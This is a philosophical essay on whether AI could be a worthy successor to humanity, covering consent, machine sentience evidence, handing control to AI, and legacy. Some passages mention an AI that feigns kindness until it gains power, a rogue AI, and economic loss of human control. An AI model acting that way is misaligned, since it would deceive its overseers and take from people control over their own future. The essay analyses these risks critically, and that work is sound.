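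The comparison with a flame is misleading in one respect, because people are not mere holders of their experiences in the way a torch holds a flame. What happens to them matters a great deal, even after they have created a successor. Lighting a second torch also doesn't require putting out the first, and we could likewise create a successor without ending humanity.

Faggella has also hosted people with quite different ideas of what makes a successor worthy. On his podcast The Trajectory, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a worthy successor as a civilisation guided towards greater wisdom, with AI as a set of tools that might help us think more clearly, a description that could fit humanity itself.

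The five writers' conditions compare as follows. A dash marks a condition that plays no part in a writer's argument.

| Condition | Bostrom | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Alexander | Faggella |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Without it, nobody benefits | One of many things a good future needs | Doesn't by itself make a good successor | Its loss might be a total loss | Required |
| Individuality | — | — | — | Clearly distinct individuals | — |
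| Art and curiosity | No use if nobody enjoys them | Needs a dislike of repetition | We can't assume AIs will have them | Wanted | Must create new kinds of experience |
| Kindness to predecessors | — | Should follow from inheriting our values | Would have done the same for us | Must not replace us by force | Not one of his two traits |
| Continuity with human values | — | Essential, and in detail | Not strictly necessary | Hopes and dreams we would recognise | Not required |

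People who hold this view differ most over continuity with human values, which is also one of the easier conditions to test. Researchers can put the same moral dilemmas to an AI and to people in many countries and compare the answers. To test for curiosity, they can leave a system with no task and see whether it investigates anything. They can also give copies of a model different histories and see whether the copies come to disagree with each other.

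Kindness is harder to test, because a system that wanted power would have good reason to act kind until it gained power. All these tests also examine the machines we have now, whereas a successor might come from many rounds of redesign, mostly by other machines. Alexander thinks the AIs he would trust with the future won't appear by default, and that making a good successor takes the same kind of work as learning whether to trust it.

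### Evidence about machine sentience

None of these tests would show whether a machine can feel anything. Researchers usually approach that question by looking for features that matter in theories of human consciousness. According to global workspace theory, the brain does most of its work in specialised, unconscious processes, and information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to all of them at once. A woman driving home may steer for miles without noticing. If a child runs into the road, that information becomes available at the same time to the processes behind her memory, speech and movement.

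In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published research on a global workspace in language models, the systems behind chatbots. According to global workspace theory, such a workspace separates conscious from unconscious information in people. Anyone who finds the theory plausible should think a model is more likely to be conscious if it has such a workspace. But for several reasons, this wouldn't settle whether the model is sentient.

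Global workspace theory may be wrong. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, published a test of it against a rival, integrated information theory, using brain recordings from 256 people. Supporters of each theory had made predictions beforehand, and some of each side's predictions failed. For example, workspace theorists expected a burst of activity when an image disappeared from view, but the researchers mostly did not find one. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, and that a program on an ordinary computer chip would therefore have little or none, however it handled information.

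Even if the theory is right about people, it may not be right about machines. An office where everybody reads the same noticeboard also makes information widely available, yet nobody thinks the office is conscious. Perhaps the office is too slow and simple, or perhaps consciousness needs living cells. We can't settle this by studying how a model handles information, because the dispute is over whether handling information in the right way is enough for consciousness.

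Consciousness is also not quite the same as sentience. A mind might be aware of colours and shapes without finding anything pleasant or painful, and a workspace that broadcasts information need not make any of it feel good or bad.

Asking language models whether they have feelings doesn't help much, since they learn to write from people who constantly describe their own. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried a better method, inserting the pattern of activity that represents a concept into a model and asking whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model reported the thought and named the concept about a fifth of the time, and models rarely reported one when he had inserted nothing. This suggests that they have some limited access to their own internal states. Such access doesn't establish consciousness, since a car that warns its driver about low oil pressure has some too, and Lindsey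 did not claim that the models were conscious.

Weak evidence of sentience is a good reason to be careful. If there is a fair chance that a machine can suffer, we should probably avoid doing things to it that it seems to hate, especially when we lose little by avoiding them. We would need much better evidence to justify leaving the world to it.

### Replacement by force

A successor could meet every condition in the table except kindness and still take power in a terrible way. Alexander imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet heading for Earth and learn from its messages that the aliens plan to kill everyone and take our resources. We might defeat them with a microbe or a computer virus. Alexander bets that even Larry Page would want us to try, though the aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious individuals with hopes of their own. He thinks basic rights to life,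 liberty and property come first. He adds that if the aliens want to kill us, "they're not as superior to us as they think". He would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it did not want to replace us by force.

The appeal to rights is convincing, but the remark about superiority is more doubtful. People kill tens of billions of chickens a year, and most still think they are superior to chickens. Someone who agrees with Alexander must either say that we are less superior than we think, which may well be true, or explain why killing humans counts against the aliens' superiority when killing chickens doesn't count against ours.

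We also learn little from the remark about what the aliens would do with the Earth afterwards. Many people who are kind and lead good lives today descend from conquerors who massacred the previous inhabitants. So a violent takeover could lead to a civilisation with a great deal of value, but that would not make the takeover any less of a crime.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017) explains what would be wrong with it in "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?", without relying on any claim about who is superior. She uses the contractualism of T. M. Scanlon, on which an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People can reject a principle only because of what it would do to individuals. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

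1. Many happy people would never exist.
2. Intelligent life, civilisation and progress would end.
3. People alive at the time might die early or in pain.
4. They might suffer in other ways, for example from despair at having no future.

The people in the first reason will never exist, so nobody can reject anything on their behalf. The second reason describes a loss to the world, not to anyone in particular, so it can't make an act wrong by itself. Finneron-Burns concludes that only the last two reasons can do that. If machines kill everyone, every victim has a complaint, even if the machines later compose better music than humans did, but if people freely decide not to have children and nobody minds very much, no one has been wronged. This is compatible with her later claim that a future without humans would be no better for containing other intelligent life, because that claim is about how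 good the outcome is, not whether anyone acted wrongly.

Her account can also apply to risks, though contractualists disagree about how. Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco put the probability of human extinction from AI at 10 per cent or more. We let people drive, even though drivers occasionally kill pedestrians, because the risk to any one pedestrian is small and nearly everyone benefits from roads. A one-in-ten chance of dying is much harder to justify to somebody who never agreed to it, even if she would become rich if she survived.

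### Who could consent for everyone?

If the objection to force is that people have not agreed to it, a peaceful succession also needs their consent. It is fairly easy to see how people could consent to dying out, because each person decides only whether to have children. Shiller, who forbids forcing anyone, needs no further account of consent. But a world government run by machines would rule everybody, including people who had refused it.

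Unanimous consent would respect everyone, but eight billion people will never all agree. A majority vote is more practical. The Intrinsic Perspective recalls that the passengers on United Flight 93 voted on 11 September 2001 before they attacked the hijackers, and argues that American voters and their representatives should take decisions about AI away from the companies. That would be better than leaving them to a few executives. But the passengers were voting on whether to save themselves, not on whether to give up something that belonged to people elsewhere. An American vote to accept an AI successor would give up something that belongs to all of humanity, and Americans are only about 4 per cent of the world's population.

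There are also limits to what a majority may rightly do. It may raise a minority's taxes but not sell the minority into slavery. And a vote to hand over power permanently might be the last one, whereas people who lose an ordinary election usually accept the result partly because they may win the next.

Children are a harder problem, because a permanent handover would settle the matter for them before they could vote, and for everyone born later. Parents can agree to an operation their daughter needs now, but if it can safely wait, a good doctor will leave the decision until she is old enough to make it. Voters could give machines power for only ten years and then vote again. This would help only if the machines would step down and people still knew how to govern after ten years without practice.

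People who refused could perhaps keep some territory and run it themselves. That might satisfy many of them, just as some religious communities are content to farm without tractors while their neighbors use them. But they could not enforce this arrangement, any more than humans could enforce a deal to divide up the galaxies. They would depend on the machines to honor it, and they had refused because they did not want to depend on machines.

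### Handing over control

Three weeks after moving to San Francisco, Teslo wrote in *Handing over humanity* that many people there count a voluntary handover to a benevolent AI among the better outcomes. Nobody would have to die, but people would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer directed. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it.

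Alexander defends handing control to AIs in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*. He defines true successionists as people who think AIs should take over even if they kill people or trample on their interests, which he calls very bad. Supporters of a handover put human interests first, but think that putting well-aligned AIs in control might serve those interests better. He thinks of the state mainly as a service provider that supplies order, coordination and redistribution. He says we will let robots collect the rubbish if they do it better than people, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently.

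Alexander's most persuasive argument is about coups. Would-be tyrants now need the cooperation of workers and soldiers, many of whom believe in democracy. Once machines can do both jobs, whoever commands the machines could seize power and perhaps never lose it. Requiring several officials to approve every order doesn't help if the officials conspire. Alexander therefore suggests that AI soldiers should be loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person. He admits that this is already a kind of handover, "just more final" than our present dependence on human soldiers.

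This may be the best way to prevent a coup, but somebody would have to decide how the machine soldiers should define democracy. People disagree about whether courts should overrule parliaments and whether prisoners should vote. Human soldiers change their minds about these questions along with everybody else, but machines might enforce one generation's answers for centuries.

Alexander next proposes that an AI could run for president. Voters would choose between ordinary politicians and a candidate that was cleverer, could not lie and wanted only to serve. Many people might reasonably vote for it, and if it had to stand again in four years, they would not have given up much. But Teslo thinks Alexander prefers his fifth proposal, in which people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. She wonders how we could ever establish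 that it was benevolent.

The comparison with rubbish collection is least helpful for this last proposal. A city can decide what counts as a clean street before it hires anyone to sweep. In politics, people often disagree about the goal itself, such as whether to flood a valley for a reservoir. Better information helps, but somebody still has to choose, and an AI that arranged the world as it saw fit would be making that choice as well as carrying it out.

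It isn't clear how much people would lose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises Adam Bales's account of three ways in which AI could disempower people. It could dominate them by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in determining humanity's future. A benevolent AI might disenfranchise people without incapacitating them. They could still marry, learn the cello and grow tomatoes, and they would probably be healthier.

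Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. Someone living under a benevolent machine government might therefore gain control of her own life while humanity lost control of its future. Alexander is mainly thinking about individuals' control of their own lives and Teslo about humanity's control of its future, which may be why neither seems likely to persuade the other.

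Belonging to a group that decides its own future makes a difference, even to members who have almost no influence on the decision. Alexander could reply that hardly anybody controls humanity's future now, since one vote among a hundred million almost never changes anything. But football supporters have just as little individual effect. None of them makes the crowd noticeably louder, yet most would object if their club sent them all home and played a recording of crowd noise.

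### Consent without an alternative

Even if everyone voted for a handover, they might do so only because they thought they had no choice. The AI developer Teslo met said nobody could now stop superintelligence and he saw no other option for humanity. She says he sounded resigned, as if somebody else had already settled the question.

Consent can still count when someone has no good alternative. A man with gangrene may agree to lose his foot because he will otherwise die, and the surgeon does nothing wrong by operating. But we would judge the surgeon very differently if he had infected the foot himself, or if he hadn't told the man that antibiotics would cure it.

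The builders of AI may be responsible for what they call unavoidable, since they are the ones making the machines. Any one of them can reply that her competitors would carry on if she resigned. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives its author's views and not necessarily the company's, describes how competition might lead people to give up control. Suppose a company's AI can do research, negotiate contracts and run factories better than people can. Human managers only slow it down, so they have a strong incentive to let it run things without them. If this happens throughout the economy, people lose their dominant place in it, even though nobody proposed that they should.

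Something similar happens at concerts. A few people stand up to see better, the people behind them have to stand too, and soon everyone is standing and nobody has a better view than before. No one can improve their view by sitting down alone. But the fact that everyone is standing doesn't show that they wanted to stand, or that they couldn't all sit down if somebody on the stage asked them to.

The developer may also have overlooked the option of pausing. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) reports that Christiano now sees a meaningful risk that AI will take over within six to twelve months, and a 50 per cent chance of disaster if companies go as fast as they can. Christiano wants them to pause progress on the most advanced algorithms until security and alignment have caught up. He admits that slowing down could have painful consequences, partly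 because somebody might steal the systems. But people can decide whether to accept those consequences only if they know that pausing is possible.

People also need a chance to refuse. In November 2026 Axios reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said he had always argued that legitimate democratic processes should govern the technology. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* replies that such a process would begin by deciding whether to build it at all. Anthropic and a nonprofit partner once asked roughly a thousand Americans to help revise the principles that guide Anthropic's AI, Claude, but nobody asked them whether there should be a machine that could replace them.

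Companies might say that people consent by using AI every day. In 1748, David Hume answered some philosophers who made a similar argument, that anyone who stays in a country consents to its government. He wrote that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, though others carried him aboard while he slept and he would drown if he left.

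## Whether machine heirs could carry on a human legacy

People who had freely agreed to a machine successor would probably still want it to continue some of their work. A botanist who has spent forty years on an unfinished catalogue of mosses hopes that somebody will finish it after she dies. If humans die out, only machines could finish it. Whether that would satisfy her depends on why she cares about those who come after her. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gave the best-known account of why people care about those who outlive them.

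### Two ways for the world to end

In *The Afterlife* (2012), lectures that became the book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler imagines that you will live a normal lifespan but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. He does not believe in personal survival after death. The asteroid would end the "collective afterlife", his term for the lives of others that continue on Earth after one's own death.

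He expects that few people would be indifferent to this, even though the collision would not shorten their lives and they would never experience it. So we care about more than our own experiences. He also doubts that many people would weigh the loss of friendship against the end of torture to decide whether to be sorry. People simply want the things they value to last, which is one reason they write wills.

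Many projects would also lose their point. A cancer researcher may not expect a cure in her lifetime, and most of its value would lie in the patients it saved over later decades. She works cheerfully knowing that she will die, since others could still find the cure and patients could still benefit from it. The asteroid would prevent both. Scheffler thinks people would also be less keen to have children, reform institutions or protect the environment, and perhaps to write novels, since novelists usually have readers in mind.

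But the asteroid also kills everyone you love, and horror at that could explain most of your reaction. Scheffler removes this complication with a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which humans are infertile and nobody has given birth for over twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early, so the only difference from the ordinary world is that no new people will be born. In the novel, most people sink into apathy and even lose interest in sex.

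Scheffler doesn't insist on the details, but he finds it plausible that people would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do. He infers that, in one respect, the arrival of strangers not yet born matters more to us than our own survival. We can lead full lives knowing we will die, but could not do so nearly as well if we knew nobody would follow us.

A selfish explanation is that the youngest people would grow old with nobody to care for them. Scheffler replies by supposing that well-programmed robots look after them until they die, and he finds it unbelievable that people would then be calm about the end of humanity. But these robots are only nurses, and they might keep our botanist comfortable in her last years without any interest in moss.

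Scheffler's thought experiments directly support the claim that many things would matter less to us if we stopped expecting future people. He thinks we also tacitly believe that these things really would be less valuable, and that we would have less reason to care about them. A drug that made you falsely believe humanity would continue might restore your enthusiasm, but you would hardly think it as good as actually restoring humanity's future. Scheffler accepts that we could be mistaken about what our activities are worth. He also thinks some things, such as friendship and relief from severe pain, would still matter to the last people alive.

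### How much we depend on future people

Scheffler's critics think he exaggerates this dependence. According to a review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Susan Wolf agrees that news of our coming extinction would be disorienting, but thinks people ought eventually to "snap out of it" and go on creating beauty, gaining wisdom and helping each other. She seems right about much of life. A hospice nurse doesn't find her work pointless, even though none of her patients will recover. But Wolf's advice does little for a cancer researcher, who would do better to become a nurse because a cure might come too late to help anyone.

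Harry Frankfurt suggests that we may want humanity to continue largely because natural selection gave us the desire. That may be so, but an evolved desire is still a desire, as Scheffler points out about wanting descendants. Frankfurt and Wolf raise a more difficult objection, which Mark Johnston reports in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*. If the absence of future people would ruin our own lives, we have a self-regarding reason to hope for them, and the thought experiments don't show that we are especially unselfish. Johnston adds that a few more generations might then be enough for us. Scheffler answers that the word "egoism" matters little, since we would be just as vulnerable to the fate of people we never meet.

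Johnston also denies that something matters more to us than our own lives just because other things depend on it. We could not value anything if the Big Bang had not happened, but nobody cares more about the Big Bang than about her husband. He proposes a fairer comparison. Everyone you love is in a prison that a bomb will destroy in an hour. You can open the prison and save them, but if you do, a doomsday device will wipe out humanity after they have all died natural deaths. Many people who find Scheffler convincing might still open the prison. Johnston thinks this test is also imperfect, because the people of the future would vastly outnumber the people you love.

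Johnston's most famous objection is that humanity might be a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money and collapses when nobody new joins. Suppose a life can be valuable only if valuable lives come after it. The last generation has no successors, so its lives are not valuable. Then neither are the lives of the generation before it, and so on back to the first. Since the universe will one day be unable to support life, it would follow that nobody has ever had a valuable life. He concludes that we should reject this condition. Eating, dancing and talking with friends are good in themselves, whatever happens later.

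This refutes the condition, but Scheffler need not accept that condition, and Johnston is unsure whether he would. Scheffler says we require only that humanity last for a healthy and indefinitely long time after us, not forever. A more modest view is that future people add to the value of some of what we do. A bridge is worth more if people cross it for two hundred years than for two, but it was still worth building even if it eventually falls down. On this view, we can ask whether machines would add as much value as people would to each thing we leave behind.

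### From human heirs to human-like ones

In a footnote, Scheffler imagines a new species of nonhuman persons suddenly appearing on Earth just as humans disappear. He thinks they might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours, but he doubts that they would seem just as good. People like to feel that they have a place in the future, so that it resembles "a party one had to leave early" rather than a gathering of strangers, and he doubts that the new species could give us this feeling. His doubt is less convincing about machines that had lived with us for a century before we disappeared, because they would not all be strangers.

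Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, is much more hopeful about such heirs. He starts from Scheffler's conclusion and argues as follows:

1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in our lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to support what gives our lives meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
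4. Creating artificial offspring is more likely than having biological children to secure a collective afterlife that sustains meaning.
5. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

Danaher makes room for machines by expanding Scheffler's collective afterlife from human beings to "human-like beings" living in conditions roughly like ours. These beings must perceive the world and act in it much as we do, care about similar things, and be willing to build on our knowledge, art and traditions. They need not go through childhood or love their makers, so the parental analogy matters less to him than the word "offspring" suggests. His model is Data, the android in *Star Trek*, preferably the version with an emotion chip.

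Unlike Shiller, Danaher bases his argument on the meaning of our lives now rather than the happiness of the machines. His argument doesn't require humanity to die out, because he says humans can go on having children while engineers build machine heirs as a second way to carry on our legacy. He claims only that we have a reason to build them, which other reasons might outweigh.

He argues that a biological connection is unnecessary because in the infertile world we would miss strangers, not just our own descendants. This shows that our heirs need not be our relatives, but since the missing strangers are all human, it doesn't show that machines could be our heirs.

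Danaher also asks you to suppose that the next generation consists entirely of beings like Data, and that a meteor or a computer virus will destroy them thirty days after you die. He expects you to feel as much despair as in Scheffler's original case, and concludes that artificial heirs would sustain the same meaning as human ones. This doesn't follow, because people can be desperate to keep a second-best thing when it is all they have left. A family who lost their house in a flood would be distraught if their caravan then burned down, though they would much rather have had the house. A better test would be to suppose that humans become infertile and beings like Data carry on. People would probably be less miserable than in James's novel, but it is hard to believe that most would feel no loss.

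Danaher points out that we cannot directly observe anyone else's experiences and have to infer them from behaviour, so he says we should accept that artificial offspring are sentient if they behave as though they are. But other people also have brains like ours, which developed in the same way, whereas a machine might only have learned to imitate us. If it felt nothing, our confidence that we had heirs might be too much like the effect of Scheffler's drug.

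Another objection is that our values come from having bodies like ours. Danaher replies that engineers could give machines bodies, and that the pursuit of knowledge, the making of art and the relief of suffering don't require hunger or disease. He adds that the machines might make up for whatever they lacked with achievements beyond our reach. His reply is most convincing about knowledge. Much of our art is about desire, illness and growing old, and a being that had never experienced them might find it dull.

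Danaher has two replies to the worry that such heirs are too far off to matter to us. He thinks progress in robotics and AI may bring them sooner than we expect. He also thinks we needn't live to see them, provided humanity is committed to making them and likely to succeed. The second reply seems right, since medieval masons could take satisfaction in a cathedral that their grandchildren would finish.

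### Heirs who are harder to kill

Danaher thinks artificial heirs could be better than human ones because they would be less fragile. They would not catch our diseases, and they might be tireless in research and less easily distracted. They could cross the long distances between stars without food or oxygen, and so survive the death of our sun. Women would not have to bear them. They might live indefinitely and detect injuries without feeling pain.

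He also suggests that longer-lasting heirs are a sensible precaution in case Johnston's Ponzi objection has some force. But if value required an endless chain of successors, machines that lasted a trillion years would fail as completely as humans who lasted a century. Danaher replies that some theories allow the universe to go on forever, and that hardier heirs would be an improvement even if it doesn't.

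Building even a sturdy heir could make the future less secure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 90 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years, and that artificial offspring would carry on in half the cases where it did not. Creating them would raise the chance that either humans or their heirs survived from 90 to 95 per cent. But if the attempt also brought a 6 per cent risk of a disaster that left neither humans nor suitable heirs, the chance would fall to about 89 per cent, slightly worse than if nobody had tried. Danaher acknowledges that clever robots might be dangerous and says we should proceed with care. His fourth step therefore depends on how dangerous the attempt is, which we can't learn from philosophy.

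Danaher also wants the machines' abilities to be at most slightly beyond the normal human range, since much cleverer beings might stop caring about our projects. It isn't clear how anyone could keep them within that limit for long, because they could make cleverer offspring. Scheffler also thinks that many of our values depend on our vulnerability. Danaher answers that machines could still suffer accidents, violence and power cuts. But the less they have in common with us, the fewer of our concerns they are likely to share, so making them tougher may weaken the legacy their toughness is meant to protect.

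### What could pass to machines

A half-finished cure for a human disease is a poor legacy to leave to machines if no humans remain. Scheffler and Danaher both use a cure for cancer as an example of work that needs a future, but Danaher's machine heirs would not get cancer. They could complete the research faithfully, but the cure would at most help other animals, such as dogs. If humans were still alive, machines might be the best heirs a cancer researcher could have, since they might find the cure sooner than her human colleagues would.

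A mathematical problem passes to machines more easily, because a proof is correct whoever writes it and a reader doesn't have to be human to enjoy it. But someone who leaves a proof half finished usually wants others to build on her work, as well as solve the problem. If machines found a different proof without looking at her notes, they would have solved her problem without inheriting anything from her. She could be pleased that the problem had been solved and still feel that her work had been wasted.

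Suppose a man has spent his life keeping Welsh alive. Machines could speak it perfectly and never forget a word, so it might be safer with them than with his grandchildren, who may move to London and stop speaking it. But people use a living language to flirt, quarrel and complain about the rain. If machines talked to each other in some faster code and kept Welsh for ceremonies, it would survive much as Latin does. If they used Welsh in their daily lives, they would change it to suit themselves, as speakers always have. He might consider that a triumph, or he might realise that he had loved Welsh because his neighbours spoke it.

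Whether machines could continue a religious practice depends partly on the religion. They could recite prayers, but believers would have to decide whether a machine could really pray. They couldn't fast if they never ate, and they would hold few funerals if they rarely died. A religion that offers salvation only to human beings would have no one to save once humans were gone. One that aims to free all sentient beings from suffering could include machines more easily, though it would have little to offer them if, as Danaher hopes, they never suffered.

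A family line defined by blood ends with the last child. But families have sometimes adopted grown men to keep a name or a business going, and a robot that had worked in the family vineyard for thirty years might be a more natural heir than a distant cousin. It would be the heir because of those thirty years, not because engineers had built it to be human-like, since a machine that was equally everybody's offspring would not continue any particular family.

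Machines could carry on much of our work, especially where it doesn't need human beneficiaries or human bodies, but this might not be what we most want. In *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, Metz (2016) argues that the fate of humanity matters to us because we are attached to humanity, not because we contribute to it. If he is right, we could be glad if machines finished everything we had started and still have reason to regret our own end.

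### Heirs as insurance

Machine heirs are easier to defend if humans are going to die out anyway. In "Human Extinction and AI" (2024), Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça propose preparing artificial successors in case a catastrophe, such as runaway climate change or an uncontrollable pandemic, ends humanity. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their article, describes the plan as an insurance policy and notes that Lavazza and Vilaça would also consider human extinction tragic. The plan resembles life insurance more than house insurance, because it would benefit only those who outlive the people who set it up, and people buy life insurance because they care about the beneficiaries.

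Machine successors intended as insurance against human extinction might not survive if the catastrophe were a rogue AI. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that a network of successors might already be in place and able to resist it. But building such a network would seem to require solving the problem of AI safety, and the commentary argues that machines able to protect our successors from the rogue AI should be able to protect us as well. Even if the rogue AI had no wish to interfere with the successors, it could want the computers they ran on. The successors would be poor insurance if their survival depended on the AI that caused the catastrophe.

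Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the rogue AI might itself be a reasonably satisfactory successor. This is possible but unlikely, since people usually fear a powerful tool that pursues a badly chosen goal. The commentary borrows an example in which an AI gives everyone cancer to find a cure as fast as possible. That AI would finish the researcher's project, but she would not think of it as her heir.

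A further difficulty is that Lavazza and Vilaça seem willing to accept successors that have no experiences. Some philosophers think a person survives if her memories, beliefs and desires continue in the right way. If an unconscious machine could have these, we might survive human extinction without being conscious. According to the commentary, this probably wouldn't be worth much. Few people would want extra years as a sleepwalker, even to finish an ambitious novel, if nobody would ever consciously read it. The case for the insurance is therefore much stronger if the successors would be conscious.

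Critics may also worry that the money would do more good if it were spent on preventing extinction. Scheffler warns that belief in a personal afterlife can make people too ready to accept the end of life on Earth, and confidence in machine heirs could do the same. But it would be irresponsible never to plan for failure. The best preparations would be useful even if humanity survived. Examples include durable archives and robots that could keep hospitals running when nurses fell ill in a pandemic.

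## Whether a good succession could still be a tragedy

Suppose that humanity dies out and the machines that follow do everything anyone had hoped they would. They are sentient and happy, they finish work that people left undone, such as a botanist's catalogue of mosses, and nobody forced anyone to make way for them. Someone could agree that this went well and still call it a tragedy. Whether she contradicts herself depends on what she means by "tragedy".

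### Three senses of "tragedy"

In the sense newspapers use, a tragedy is a very bad event, such as an earthquake that flattens a school. Someone who calls a succession good on the whole and also a tragedy in this sense would have to take back one of those claims, because it can't also be very bad on the whole. They could still say that it was very bad for somebody, just as closing a coal mine may be good for the world and terrible for the town beside it.

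Aristotle's idea of tragedy was narrower. In the *Poetics*, he says the best tragedies show a person, neither saint nor villain, who falls from good fortune into misery because of a serious mistake. Oedipus kills a stranger on the road without knowing the man is his father. We pity him because he doesn't deserve what follows, and we are afraid because we might make such a mistake ourselves. The earthquake is not a tragedy in this sense, unless the school collapsed because an honest builder made an error in his calculations.

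Humanity could fall as Aristotle's tragic heroes do if well-meaning engineers misjudged the successor they were building. But most people would suffer for a mistake they had no part in, unlike Oedipus, who suffers for his own. A rice farmer in Laos who loses his land because of a miscalculation in California is less like Oedipus than like the people of Thebes, who catch the plague because of what Oedipus did.

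Hegel thought that the greatest tragedies set two justified claims against each other. In Sophocles's *Antigone*, a young woman defies the king's order by burying her brother, who died attacking the city. She is right that she owes her brother a burial, and the king is right that a city needs laws. Each goes wrong by refusing to see that the other has a point. Hegel's account leaves the most room for a good outcome that is also a tragedy, because even the better choice may override a justified claim.

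It does need two conflicting claims, however. Until engineers build sentient machines, which may have claims of their own, the conflict would have to be among people, such as between couples who want no children and neighbours who want humanity to last.

### Why extinction might be both tragic and good

The philosopher Todd May (2018), in *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, tentatively suggests that our extinction would be a tragedy but "might just be a good thing". He takes his sense of "tragedy" from the theatre, where a tragic character often commits a serious wrong but keeps our sympathy as he falls. In this case, the character is humanity. May's account is close to Aristotle's, except that Aristotle's character makes a mistake rather than doing wrong.

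The wrong is what we do to other animals. We heat the climate, ruin ecosystems, take over habitats as our population grows, and breed many millions of animals for miserable lives in factory farms. May accepts that other animals also kill cruelly, but no other species does so on anything like our scale. He thinks our extinction would simply be good if this were all we did. It would be a tragedy because humans also bring things to the planet that other animals can't, such as science, painting, and wonder at the universe.

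One objection is that nobody would be left to miss these things. May answers that we take part in art and science because we think they are worthwhile, so the world would lose something if they stopped. He grants that this judgement is made from a human viewpoint, but so is every other judgement in the discussion.

May weighs the loss against the suffering by asking how many people we would sacrifice to preserve Shakespeare's works. He thinks even one innocent person would be too many. If a terrorist had planted a bomb in the Louvre, he adds, few of us would seriously consider saving the paintings instead of the visitors. He concludes that the suffering of animals outweighs everything our culture adds, unless animals matter enormously less than people do.

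In the Shakespeare example, the refusal to kill shows that killing is wrong, but it doesn't show that the plays are worth little. Most people would also refuse to kill one innocent person to save five, and they don't infer that five lives are worth less than one. The Louvre example avoids this problem because the rescuers don't kill anyone.

But May's comparison also leaves out the happiness of future people, though it counts the suffering of future animals. He could defend this by saying that animals will suffer if humanity continues, while people who are never born will miss nothing. He similarly says that preventing future lives is quite different from asking living people to end theirs, because the living have much to lose. But by this reasoning, the happiness of machines that nobody has built wouldn't count for much either, so May's argument gives little support to anyone who wants humanity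 to make way for happier beings.

May had written that there was no reason to expect humanity's destructive practices to diminish soon, and that ending the wrong would probably require ending the species. Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018) asks why we shouldn't just stop destroying the world. May's second claim is hard to believe of factory farming, since people lived for some 300,000 years without it. In *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, a summary of his later book, May compares the species to a prospective child who is somehow "destined" to cause irreparable harm. A couple who knew this might well decide against having the child, but if they only feared it, they would bring the child up carefully. May himself has not claimed certainty. In a passage of the book that Delight Springs (2026) quotes, he calls the ideas in his column "very preliminary",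 though he thinks it may not be crazy to ask whether the world would be better off without us.

May argues that our extinction would be a tragedy but might also be a good thing. He imagines that we leave the planet to the animals, and a machine successor would change both judgments. If the machines went on painting, doing science and wondering at the stars, much of what he would mourn would survive, and our end would be less of a tragedy. Whether it would be a good thing would depend on how the machines treated animals. They would have no reason to eat them, but they might clear forests to make room for solar panels.

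### What the right choice leaves behind

In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), Bernard Williams explained how someone can choose rightly and still lose something that the choice doesn't make up for. Philosophers call what is left over a moral remainder. Williams compared conflicts between obligations with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. If you believe that a shop shuts at five and then learn that it shuts at six, you drop the old belief. But if you want to stay at a party and also want to catch the last train, you may still wish you were at the party as you stand on the platform. Williams thought that obligations resemble desires in this respect. When two obligations conflict and you rightly act on one, you haven't discovered that the other was false, and it may survive as regret.

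Martha Nussbaum developed the idea in *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986). In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter or lose his expedition. Nussbaum thinks the chorus blames him less for choosing the sacrifice than for afterwards treating the killing as something he can want wholeheartedly.

On the opposing view, once somebody has chosen the better outcome, there is nothing left to mourn. She already counted every loss when she chose, so grieving afterwards would count those losses twice. For example, a woman who pays £10 for a book that is worth £15 to her doesn't mourn the £10.

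A small case can test both views. A man is on his way to see his daughter play the lead in her school play, which has only one performance. He finds a stranger collapsed in the street, stays with him until the ambulance comes, and misses the play. The stranger lives, and everyone, including the daughter, agrees that the father did the right thing.

It would still be odd if he went home cheerful. He will probably tell his daughter he is sorry and try to make it up to her. The stranger's life matters far more than the play, but saving it doesn't compensate her for his absence. The woman who gave up £10 got the book herself, whereas here the stranger gains and the daughter loses. The father shouldn't wish he had acted differently, but he has good reason to be sad about what was lost.

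A defender of the opposing view might say that the father's sadness at missing his daughter's play is only a useful habit. Fathers who feel bad about missing plays miss fewer of them, so we are glad they do, although on this view there is nothing to feel bad about. This would explain why people encourage the feeling but not why it follows the facts so closely. If the school put on another performance and he attended, most of his sadness would fade, because his daughter would have got back most of what she had lost.

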